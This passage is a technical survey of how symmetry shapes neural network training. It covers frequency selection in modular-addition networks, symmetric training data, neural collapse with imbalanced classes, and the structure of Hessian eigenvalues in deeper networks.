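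Morwani and colleagues also constructed networks that compute every sum correctly with units that mix frequencies, so symmetry and perfect accuracy alone do not guarantee single-frequency units. These networks have smaller margins. In experiments with p = 71, trained units with squared activations were almost pure waves. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, a unit's strongest frequency typically carried about 90 percent of its power.

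A second theorem covers groups whose irreducible group representations are all real, provided they satisfy an inequality that holds for the permutation groups up to S₅. Each unit again uses one irreducible group representation, and the network uses all the non-trivial ones. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues usually used only two out of six, but they had 128 ReLU units, whereas the theorem requires squared activations and, for S₅, 1,190 units. If the inequality fails, each unit still uses one irreducible group representation, but the network may not use all the non-trivial ones.

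Both theorems describe global minima and do not establish that gradient descent reaches them.

### How one frequency wins

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the training process for any finite group. Their network also has squared activations and is trained on the complete table. Training has two stages. In the first, each unit's weight vectors u, v and w keep length 1 and only change direction, while a small fixed factor keeps all scores close to zero. In the second, the directions stay fixed and only the factor grows.

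When the scores are small, the loss is almost linear in them, so the units barely influence one another. Each unit separately increases an energy. For modular addition, this energy is the sum over frequencies of the product of the unit's three wave amplitudes, reduced if the phases do not match.

The case p = 5 shows the competition. Suppose the phases already match, the three weight vectors have equal amplitudes and the constant part is zero. Let α₁ and α₂ be the amplitudes of the two frequencies, scaled so that α₁² + α₂² = 1. Up to the unit of time,

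dα₁/dt = α₁² − Eα₁ and dα₂/dt = α₂² − Eα₂, with E = α₁³ + α₂³.

The ratio α₁/α₂ grows at the relative rate α₁ − α₂, so the larger amplitude always grows relative to the smaller one. A unit that starts at (0.72, 0.69) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at (0.69, 0.72) ends at (0, 1). Doubling all numbers exchanges the two amplitudes, and the points with α₁ = α₂ form the fixed-point subspace of this exchange. A small difference between the amplitudes grows exponentially, so the balanced point is a saddle of the loss.

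He and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. From a random start, each unit ends, with probability one, with a single irreducible group representation and its complex conjugate. Every other critical point either attracts only a set of starting points that has probability zero, or is a saddle with a direction in which the energy increases, which gradient flow also avoids with probability one. For non-commutative groups, the surviving coefficients of u, v and w are matrices, and each ends with rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have.

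There are two gaps between this theorem and ordinary training. First, the theorem describes the limit of infinite time for the linearised loss, but the bound on the difference from the exact loss is useful only for a finite time. Second, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude wins if the phases match from the outset, but He et al. have proved this only for that case, and they have proved that phases align only in the case of a unit that already has a single frequency. Their theorem for random starts does not identify which frequency wins.

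Symmetry does determine how often each frequency is learned. For addition modulo a prime p, multiplying the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other. This leaves the distribution of random starting weights unchanged, so every frequency is equally likely. He et al. prove the same result for commutative groups of odd order, even where no relabelling of the numbers exchanges all the frequencies. In addition modulo 15, for example, frequency 5 repeats every three steps and frequency 1 every fifteen, so relabelling cannot exchange them. They are still equally likely because the energy is symmetric across all frequencies, which is a larger symmetry than the task has. The exact loss may lack this symmetry once the scores are no longer small.

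With many units, the competition therefore produces an even mixture of frequencies and phases. If a and b share the same input weights, the scores approach 2 for the correct answer, 1 each for a + a and b + b, and 0 for the rest. For a = 3 and b = 4 modulo 5, the correct answer is 2, with a score of 2, and the candidates 1 and 3 each have a score of 1. (He and colleagues give the same pattern for separate input weights, but there the scores for a + a and b + b cancel if the phases are independent.) Once the correct answer has the highest score for every input, the common factor grows at least logarithmically with time in the second stage and the loss falls towards zero.

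He and colleagues tested the first stage on addition modulo 15 with 1,024 units and on a non-commutative group of 21 elements. In both cases, each unit converged to a single frequency or irreducible group representation, with the predicted alignment. The network trained on the non-commutative group also reached perfect accuracy, though they have proved this result only for commutative groups. The earlier *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the analysis of addition to ReLU units.

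For non-commutative groups, energy alone does not determine which features a network learns. Low-dimensional representations of S₄ can reach the highest energy, but the network learned higher-dimensional ones more often. At a random start, the squared size of a block's coefficients is on average proportional to its dimension, which gives larger blocks an initial advantage. By contrast, the largest block of S₅ never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks. The possible features are the same in both settings, but which ones a network learns depends on its activation function, width and training method.

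### Training data that are too symmetric

Grokking requires a table with missing entries, a case that He and colleagues leave open. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studies the effect of which entries are missing. It uses recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks. A recursive feature machine fits the training data with a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. It then measures how strongly its predictions depend on each direction of the input, gives more weight to the important directions, and repeats both steps.

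The symmetries they consider are those that leave the answer a + b unchanged: the shifts (a, b) → (a + k, b − k) and reflections such as the swap (a, b) → (b, a). The swap leaves the 61 sums of the form a + a modulo 61 in place. Tomàs and colleagues held out exactly these sums and trained on the other 3,660, which the swap pairs up.

| Kernel | Random examples moved from training to test set | Test accuracy |
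|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 98% |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| Quadratic | 100 | 62% |
| Quadratic | 200 | 91% |

Removing a single training example raised the Gaussian kernel's accuracy from 0 to 98 percent. Removing examples in pairs, (a, b) together with (b, a), did not help either kernel, however many pairs were removed. For multiplication modulo 61 and a different reflection, the Gaussian kernel needed about 20 removals.

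The feature weights learned from the symmetric set suggest why, since they encoded only the swap. The machine could therefore infer a + b from b + a but nothing else, and a sum a + a has no partner to infer it from. Tomàs and colleagues confirmed this by starting the machine with such weights and training it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It answered a test example correctly if and only if the training set contained the swapped example, which places the test example in the orbit of the training data under the swap.

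Part of this behaviour follows from equivariance, since a machine that starts with equal weight on all directions keeps the swap symmetry of its training set. But this symmetry does not force the machine to fail, because the swap also leaves the correct answer unchanged. When Tomàs and colleagues used the same training set but started the machine with weights that encode a different reflection, it answered all the held-out sums correctly. They conclude that symmetric data are not the whole explanation, and they have no proof. A neural network might also avoid this failure, because its random starting weights already break the swap symmetry.

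### Where a bifurcation would have to be

These results use symmetry mainly to divide functions into blocks. The margin theorems add an optimisation argument, and He and colleagues study trajectories near saddles, but neither approach tracks a critical point as a control parameter changes. In the p = 5 example, the balanced unit is a saddle from the start, so the choice of a frequency is spontaneous symmetry breaking on a fixed landscape. Removing one example from a symmetric training set changes the problem, but this is forced symmetry breaking, and Tomàs and colleagues do not identify an eigenvalue that crosses zero.

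The network with squared activations, with all its weights free and weight decay γ, also has no bifurcation at zero, the most obvious place for one. Each score is a sum of products of three weights, so zero remains a minimum for every γ > 0, as in the earlier linear network with three weights in a row. No frequency can branch off from zero, and single-frequency solutions have to appear away from it. With ReLU units, only two weights multiply, so the task and weight decay both contribute at second order, but the smooth theory does not apply at zero because ReLU has a kink there.

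## Does the prediction survive approximate symmetry and realistic architectures?

The branching theorems assume an exact symmetry, a smooth loss and critical points that are isolated apart from their symmetric copies. But real data sets are uneven, and deep networks have broad valleys of equally good solutions. The pitchfork is a good place to start because we can calculate exactly how a small asymmetry changes it.

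### A slightly uneven pitchfork

Add a constant h > 0 to the equation for a pitchfork:

dx/dt = h + λx − x³.

Changing the sign of x no longer preserves the equation, so this is forced symmetry breaking. One stable solution now runs smoothly from small to large positive x, and nothing bifurcates at λ = 0. The other two solutions appear together at the value of λ where the right-hand side and its slope are both zero. The slope gives λ = 3x², and substituting this gives x³ = −h/2, so

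λ = 3(h/2)^(2/3).

The table lists the solutions for h = 0.01.

| λ | Favoured stable solution | Unstable solution | Other stable solution | Stable solutions if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.010 | none | none | 0 |
| 0 | 0.215 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.088 | 0.342 | −0.171 (the two are just appearing) | −0.171 | ±0.296 |
| 1 | 1.005 | −0.010 | −0.995 | ±1 |

At λ = 0, an asymmetry of h = 0.01 moves the solution by 0.215, because the shift grows as the cube root of h. At λ = 1, the shift is only 0.005. The symmetric theory therefore lists the solutions accurately away from the transition but describes the transition poorly. If λ increases slowly from a negative value, the system always follows the branch favoured by the asymmetry.

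Random initialisation, by contrast, leaves the equation unchanged and sets only the starting point. At λ = 1, the unstable solution at −0.010 separates the starting points that lead to one stable solution from those that lead to the other. If the initial x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, 54 percent of runs end on the favoured side. The share rises to 84 percent with a standard deviation of 0.01 and to practically 100 percent with 0.001. A small imbalance in the data can therefore decide the outcome when the initial weights are tiny, even though both solutions remain stable.

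Uneven data can supply such an h only for a symmetry of the data. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged on every input, so no data set can favour one ordering of the units over the other. This remains true after the units have specialised, because specialisation makes the weights less symmetric but leaves the symmetry of the loss unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, cautiously call the point at which neurons begin to specialise a "symmetry-breaking-like crossover" and add that whether a sharp transition exists depends on the model.

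Symmetries between inputs or classes are more fragile. When Arjevani and Field doubled the weights of half the teacher's units, the trained student followed the smaller symmetry group. That change was large and still left an exact symmetry, so classification with unequal classes is a more realistic test.

### Neural collapse with unequal classes

Neural collapse removes the differences between the last hidden activations within each class. The class means, measured from their average, also come to point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

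Symmetry explains the simplex if the classes are interchangeable and the solution keeps that symmetry. Every permutation of the classes then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, so all class means have the same length and the angle between any two is the same. But interchangeable classes do not guarantee a symmetric solution. Arjevani analyses a common simplified model that treats the last hidden activations as free parameters F, multiplied by an output matrix W. Without weight decay, every pair (W, F) whose product WF equals the labels is a global minimum, whether or not the activations have collapsed.

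A penalty on both matrices selects the collapsed solutions. Take the loss

½‖WF − Y‖² + (γ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖F‖²),

where Y contains one column per example, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes, the problem splits into one copy of the two-weight network for each class. A class with n examples has strength √n. Its correct output is 1 − γ/√n if √n exceeds γ, and zero otherwise.

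Suppose γ = 5, two classes have 400 examples each, and the other two have n each. The angles in the table are between the means of the two small classes, measured from the average of the four class means.

| Examples in each small class | Correct output, large classes | Correct output, small classes | Angle between small classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 109.5° |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 113° |
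| 36 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 105° |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 95° |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 63° |
| 25 or fewer | 0.75 | 0 | the means coincide |

The tetrahedron is barely distorted at a class-size ratio of four to one, but the small classes merge at sixteen to one. This merger is a true bifurcation, the same pitchfork as in the two-weight network, with class size as the control parameter. The examples within each class remain interchangeable, and their activations stay identical. In 2023, Hien Dang and colleagues published a general treatment of imbalanced classes in deep linear networks, in which the class means are perpendicular before centring and their lengths depend on class size.

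Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In 2021 Cong Fang and colleagues studied a related model with this loss. They proved that the output weights of the small classes become identical as the imbalance grows without limit, which they called minority collapse. In their computations, the weights merged at a finite imbalance ratio. The symmetry group alone would not have been enough to predict this, because interchangeable small classes can also stay apart, and the ratio at which they merge depends on the loss and the penalty.

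### Valleys instead of points

Bifurcation theory starts from a critical point whose only flat directions come from continuous symmetries or from the bifurcation itself. Minima of deep networks rarely meet this condition. Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's theorem that, in sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations, all global minima belong to a single connected set. One can then list discrete configurations only by grouping together all the solutions along a valley.

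Huang and Deng attribute these valleys to rescaling and permutation symmetry. These symmetries cannot fully explain the valleys, because permutations produce no flat directions and rescaling produces far too few. Arjevani counts the flat directions in a three-layer ReLU network that learns the sum of ReLUs from the student–teacher problem. The network has ten inputs, ten units in each hidden layer, and 231 parameters. At one large family of global minima, the Hessian has 120 zero eigenvalues, and rescaling accounts for only 20 of them.

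The other hundred zero eigenvalues arise when all the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer are positive. Its units are then always active, so their ReLUs have no effect and the weights W₂ and W₃ matter only through their product W₃W₂. Any change to W₂ that W₃ cancels leaves the function unchanged. Arjevani proves that at least 90 zero eigenvalues of this kind occur at almost every point in this region, whatever the data and the loss, even where the gradient is not zero. They disappear if ReLU is replaced with GELU, a smooth activation.

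Each of these extra flat directions adds an equation to the Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction, so the irreducible group representation that loses stability no longer determines the form of all the equations. Weight decay removes many of these directions but not all of them, because rotating the second layer slightly and rotating the output weights to match leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Rescaling and kinks

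The group of rescalings is not compact, so the equivariant branching lemma and Liu's topological index do not cover it. Rescaling can make the weights arbitrarily large, and it changes the curvature of the loss. A single active ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a multiplies its input by aw. If it has learned aw = 1 from inputs with mean square 1, the Hessian of half the mean squared error has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + w². This eigenvalue is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and w = 0.1, although the unit computes the same function in both cases. Any prediction about curvature therefore has to specify how one measures distance between weights.

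Deeper ReLU networks also have continuous families of equivalent weights that are not rescalings. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(x − c) − (1 − c)) = ReLU(x − 1) for every c ≤ 1.

The inner unit switches on at x = c, but the outer unit hides this kink, so c can vary without changing the output. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses such hidden kinks, which arise when a second-layer unit has a negative bias, a positive weight on one first-layer unit and negative weights on all the others. The resulting symmetries exist only for some weight settings, so a network's symmetries can differ between regions of parameter space.

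Kinks also make it easy to compute the wrong Hessian. Arjevani gives the example of averaging ReLU(x − w) over Gaussian inputs x. The average is a smooth function of w, with second derivative 0.40 at w = 0. But for each x, the second derivative is zero except at the kink, so automatic differentiation returns zero no matter how many examples are averaged. A researcher who tracks the eigenvalues of such a Hessian to find a bifurcation could miss it or put it in the wrong place.

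The missing terms cancel at a minimum where the network makes the best possible prediction for every input, because the average error for each input is zero there. The terms need not cancel at symmetric saddles and spurious minima, from which one would want to follow branches.

### Optimisers and shared coordinates

Gradient descent cannot leave a fixed-point subspace because the gradient is equivariant. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. It applies the same rule to every weight, so identical hidden units stay identical, but it does not commute with most rotations or reflections. If a loss with two weights is symmetric under reflection in the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4), the gradient at any point on this line points along it, so gradient descent that starts on the line stays there. Adam's first step changes both weights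 by the same amount, so it leaves the line.

The optimiser can also determine which family of solutions training reaches when symmetry does not distinguish between the families. For the two clouds of points in the first section, Arjevani characterises all the global minima of the smallest bias-free network that solves the task. In the experiments, Adam consistently reached one subfamily, where the curvature in the non-flat directions is much smaller than elsewhere.

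Architecture also changes the symmetry group. In a plain linear network with ten hidden layers of width 100, one can rotate each layer separately, which gives 49,500 independent directions of rotation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so neighbouring layers have to use the same coordinates. If every layer has a residual connection, only a single shared rotation remains, with 4,950 directions. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) links this kind of rotational symmetry breaking to the similar geometry of neighbouring layers. Its evidence is mainly empirical and includes a small network, an eight-layer transformer and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It offers a supporting stability argument but proves no theorems and leaves the training dynamics to future work.

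### Basins too intricate to forecast

Knowing every stable configuration is not enough to predict which one a given set of starting weights leads to. Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that for some networks this prediction is impossible in practice. Their first example trains two tanh units on eight examples, using gradient descent with a very large learning rate of 2.7. The two units can become equal, one can become the negative of the other, or the weights can grow without limit.

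The weights move chaotically within the invariant subspace, where the units are equal, rather than settling at a point. On average they are drawn towards this subspace, but some trajectories inside it are unstable to small differences between the units. The subspace's basin of attraction is therefore riddled, meaning that near any starting point that leads to the subspace there are others that lead elsewhere.

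Ly and Gong perturb the starting weights by up to ε and measure the fraction of cases in which the outcome changes. This fraction scales as ε^φ. An ordinary smooth boundary has φ = 1, so halving ε halves the fraction. In the two-unit network φ is 0.080, so halving the fraction requires making ε about 5,800 times smaller.

Part of this unpredictability does not matter for configurations. Because tanh is odd, changing the sign of both weights of the second unit turns equal units into opposite ones without changing the function, so the first two outcomes are relabelled copies of each other. Only the runaway weights are a different result. The chaos also depends on the large steps, because under gradient flow the loss falls along every trajectory and the weights cannot move chaotically forever.

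Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example is a twelve-layer convolutional network that learns handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels. Across the grid of starting weights, training switched off 1,772 different sets of units in the last hidden layer. The measured φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude in ε, so more precise starting weights did not make the outcome easier to predict. Here too, many of the outcomes differ only by relabelling, since the units of a layer are interchangeable. But they also report exponents near zero for differences between the learned functions, which relabelling cannot explain.

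For the large networks, this evidence is consistent with riddled basins but does not prove them. It limits forecasts for individual runs, but there could still be a short list of possible configurations, each occurring with a stable frequency over many runs.

### Symmetric curvature without symmetric weights

The student–teacher results in the fourth section relied on trained weights with large isotropy subgroups, which deeper networks often lack. An invariant loss need not have symmetric minima at all, since one can start with any invariant loss and make a small dent at an asymmetric point and each of its copies under the symmetry group. The Hessian can still be symmetric, as the two-cloud network in the first section showed.

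Without biases, one family of that network's global minima has the weights

W₁ = [1, 1; −1, −1], W₂ = [1, −p; −q, 1], W₃ = [−1, 1; 1, −1],

where semicolons separate rows and p and q are positive. The first layer computes the positive and the negative part of x₁ + x₂. Only one of these is nonzero for any input, so p and q never affect the output. If p and q differ, no relabelling or rescaling of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged.

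If the first layer changes by a small matrix δW₁, the output changes, to first order, by W₃D₂W₂D₁δW₁x, where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ indicate which units are active. Arjevani combines three facts.

1. Let P swap the two input coordinates. This leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, so the same units are active for x and Px. The change δW₁P therefore has the same effect on the input Px as the change δW₁ has on x.
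2. The data distribution is the same after the swap, so δW₁ and δW₁P have the same average effect.
3. The network already makes the best possible predictions. The Hessian therefore depends only on the first derivative of the output, and the loss curves equally in the directions δW₁ and δW₁P.

A second symmetry of the data reverses every input and exchanges the two class labels. The matching change to the weights exchanges p and q, so it moves the network to a different minimum. But p and q do not appear in the Hessian, so the curvature is the same at both minima. Looking only for symmetries that fix the weights therefore misses this invariance.

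For these twelve weights, the calculation gives eight eigenvalues of zero, two of about 0.21 and two of about 0.12. Symmetry makes the nonzero eigenvalues come in equal pairs, and their values come from averages over the data.

### From one repeated eigenvalue to k − 1 outliers

The Hessian of a trained network usually has a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. In 2018 Levent Sagun and colleagues observed that the number of outliers is close to the number of classes. Arjevani explains this by comparing the original problem with the symmetric reference, a nearby problem that has more symmetry.

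One way to build a reference is to simplify the architecture. In the two-cloud network with biases, forcing the two output biases to be equal makes the nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Freeing the biases adds one direction in parameter space, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem, at least one eigenvalue of each pair stays unchanged. One pair survives intact and the other two split, including the largest, which produces two isolated outliers.

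For k clouds with randomly placed centres, the reference changes the data instead. The centres form the rows of a k×k matrix C with singular value decomposition C = PDQᵀ. Replacing every singular value in D with 1 gives the orthogonal matrix PQᵀ, whose rows are the new centres. These are perpendicular and equal in length, so the k classes are exactly interchangeable.

With k = 15, the bias-free network in Arjevani's analysis has 30 units in each hidden layer and 1,800 weights. At an explicit optimal solution, 960 eigenvalues are zero. The other 840 fall into blocks determined by symmetry, and Arjevani proves that most of them are at most 32/k, so they shrink as the number of classes grows. The remaining 28 belong to two copies of the standard representation of S₁₅, with 14 directions each. (The paper's introduction says that 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero, but its decomposition leaves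 2k − 2.) At the reference, all 14 directions in a copy have the same eigenvalue because of symmetry. Returning to the original centres removes the symmetry, and one eigenvalue of multiplicity k − 1 splits into k − 1 separate outliers.

Three classes are enough to show the splitting. The matrix of inner products between the class centres, restricted to differences between classes, has two eigenvalues. If the centres are perpendicular and have length 1, both eigenvalues are 1. If the first two centres instead have an inner product of 0.3, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 1.1.

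However, "nearby" overstates how close the reference is when the centres are random. In the three-class example, the singular values of C lie between 0.84 and 1.14, so setting them all to 1 is a small change. For many random centres of length 1, they spread out roughly between 0 and 2. The largest change is then about 1, as large as the singular values of the reference, and general perturbation bounds constrain each outlier's position only weakly. The constants are also loose. For 15 classes, 32/k is 2.1, which is too large to show that those eigenvalues are small. The plotted spectra show the clusters clearly, so the explanation of their number is more convincing than the proven bounds on their positions.

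The same reasoning applies before training. Randomly initialised weights have no symmetry, but their distribution does, since every relabelling of the units is equally likely. With two inputs, two classes and 100 units per hidden layer, this forces the average Hessian of the two-cloud problem to have one eigenvalue of multiplicity at least 9,801 among 10,602, and its value is at most 0.007. Arjevani uses this to prove that a single random network of large width also has most of its eigenvalues near zero. (The calculation leaves out the contributions of the kinks.)

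### Convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and transformers

Arjevani applies the analysis in detail to one deeper architecture, a simplified version of the image classifier AlexNet. Each convolutional layer has a single channel, and the network has no biases, normalisation or dropout. The inputs are d×d images of independent Gaussian noise, and the network is trained to output the sum of the ReLUs of all the pixels. At the minima studied, the first layer only rescales the image, and all later hidden layers act linearly.

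For 10-by-10 images, 108 eigenvalues are nonzero. With a suitable measure of distance, 91 of them are exactly equal and the 108 take at most fourteen different values, although the eight rotations and reflections of the square would allow dozens. This follows from interlacing, because the fully connected part on its own is symmetric under all pixel permutations, a much larger group, and the first convolutional filter adds only eight directions to it. The result is proved, but for constructed solutions to an artificial task.

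The measure of distance matters because a symmetry of the second derivative may stretch some directions in parameter space, and then it need not force equal eigenvalues in the ordinary Hessian. Arjevani calls the resulting splitting of eigenvalues "spectral refraction". In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the eigenvalues formed narrow bands under a distance that respects permutations of the ten digits, but these bands spread into clusters under the ordinary distance.

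The digits are not interchangeable, so this approximate symmetry must come from the hidden activations. Arjevani proposes that training makes the classes more alike from layer to layer, a process called neural registration. The test applies a linear map that exchanges two class means in the hidden space, then measures how closely the mapped activations of one class match those of the other. In a ResNet-18, a network with residual connections, trained on the digits, the match improved towards the final blocks as neural collapse set in. This is a measurement in one trained network. Arjevani does not derive the Hessian of ResNet-18 and leaves the fuller treatment to later work.

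The transformer example is a brief sketch. A single attention head with a residual connection is given examples of the rule y = x + a, where a is either 1 or −1, and its task is to apply the rule to a new x. At the constructed solution, the query and key vectors are zero, so the head averages over all earlier positions with equal weight, and this average happens to equal a. If the query, key and value vectors each have length n, 3n − 3 of the Hessian's 3n eigenvalues are zero, and the three nonzero ones all involve the value vector. The Hessian therefore contains no information about the queries and keys, which allow a transformer to attend to one position more than another. Another sketch treats networks that operate on random graphs.

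### Why predicting curvature is not predicting features

These results extend symmetry arguments to deeper networks, but they predict the pattern of repeated eigenvalues in the second derivative, not the network's representations. In the three-layer network that learns a sum of ReLUs, each first-layer unit depends on a single input at the minima with a positive second layer, but W₂ can be any invertible matrix with positive entries, provided that W₃ compensates. One network's second layer can therefore keep the inputs almost separate while another's mixes them thoroughly. Although their internal representations differ, the symmetry of the second derivative forces the same pattern of repeated eigenvalues in both networks when the eigenvalues are computed using a distance that respects that symmetry.

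We cannot even tell from the pattern how many units are in use. Arjevani proves that it stays the same when some second-layer units are dead (they output zero for every input), as long as at least one still works. The simplified model of neural collapse has the same limitation. At every global minimum, including those where the activations have not collapsed, its second derivative is symmetric under all permutations of equally large classes and of the examples within them.

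Weight symmetry sometimes survives in a trained three-layer network. Arjevani shows one with seven inputs and five units per hidden layer, trained on seven clouds, whose weights approximately keep 48 of the problem's 72,576,000 permutation symmetries. Most of the 48 permute four of the clouds together with matching units in both layers. This pattern describes features, but it is a single example, and Arjevani identified it after training.
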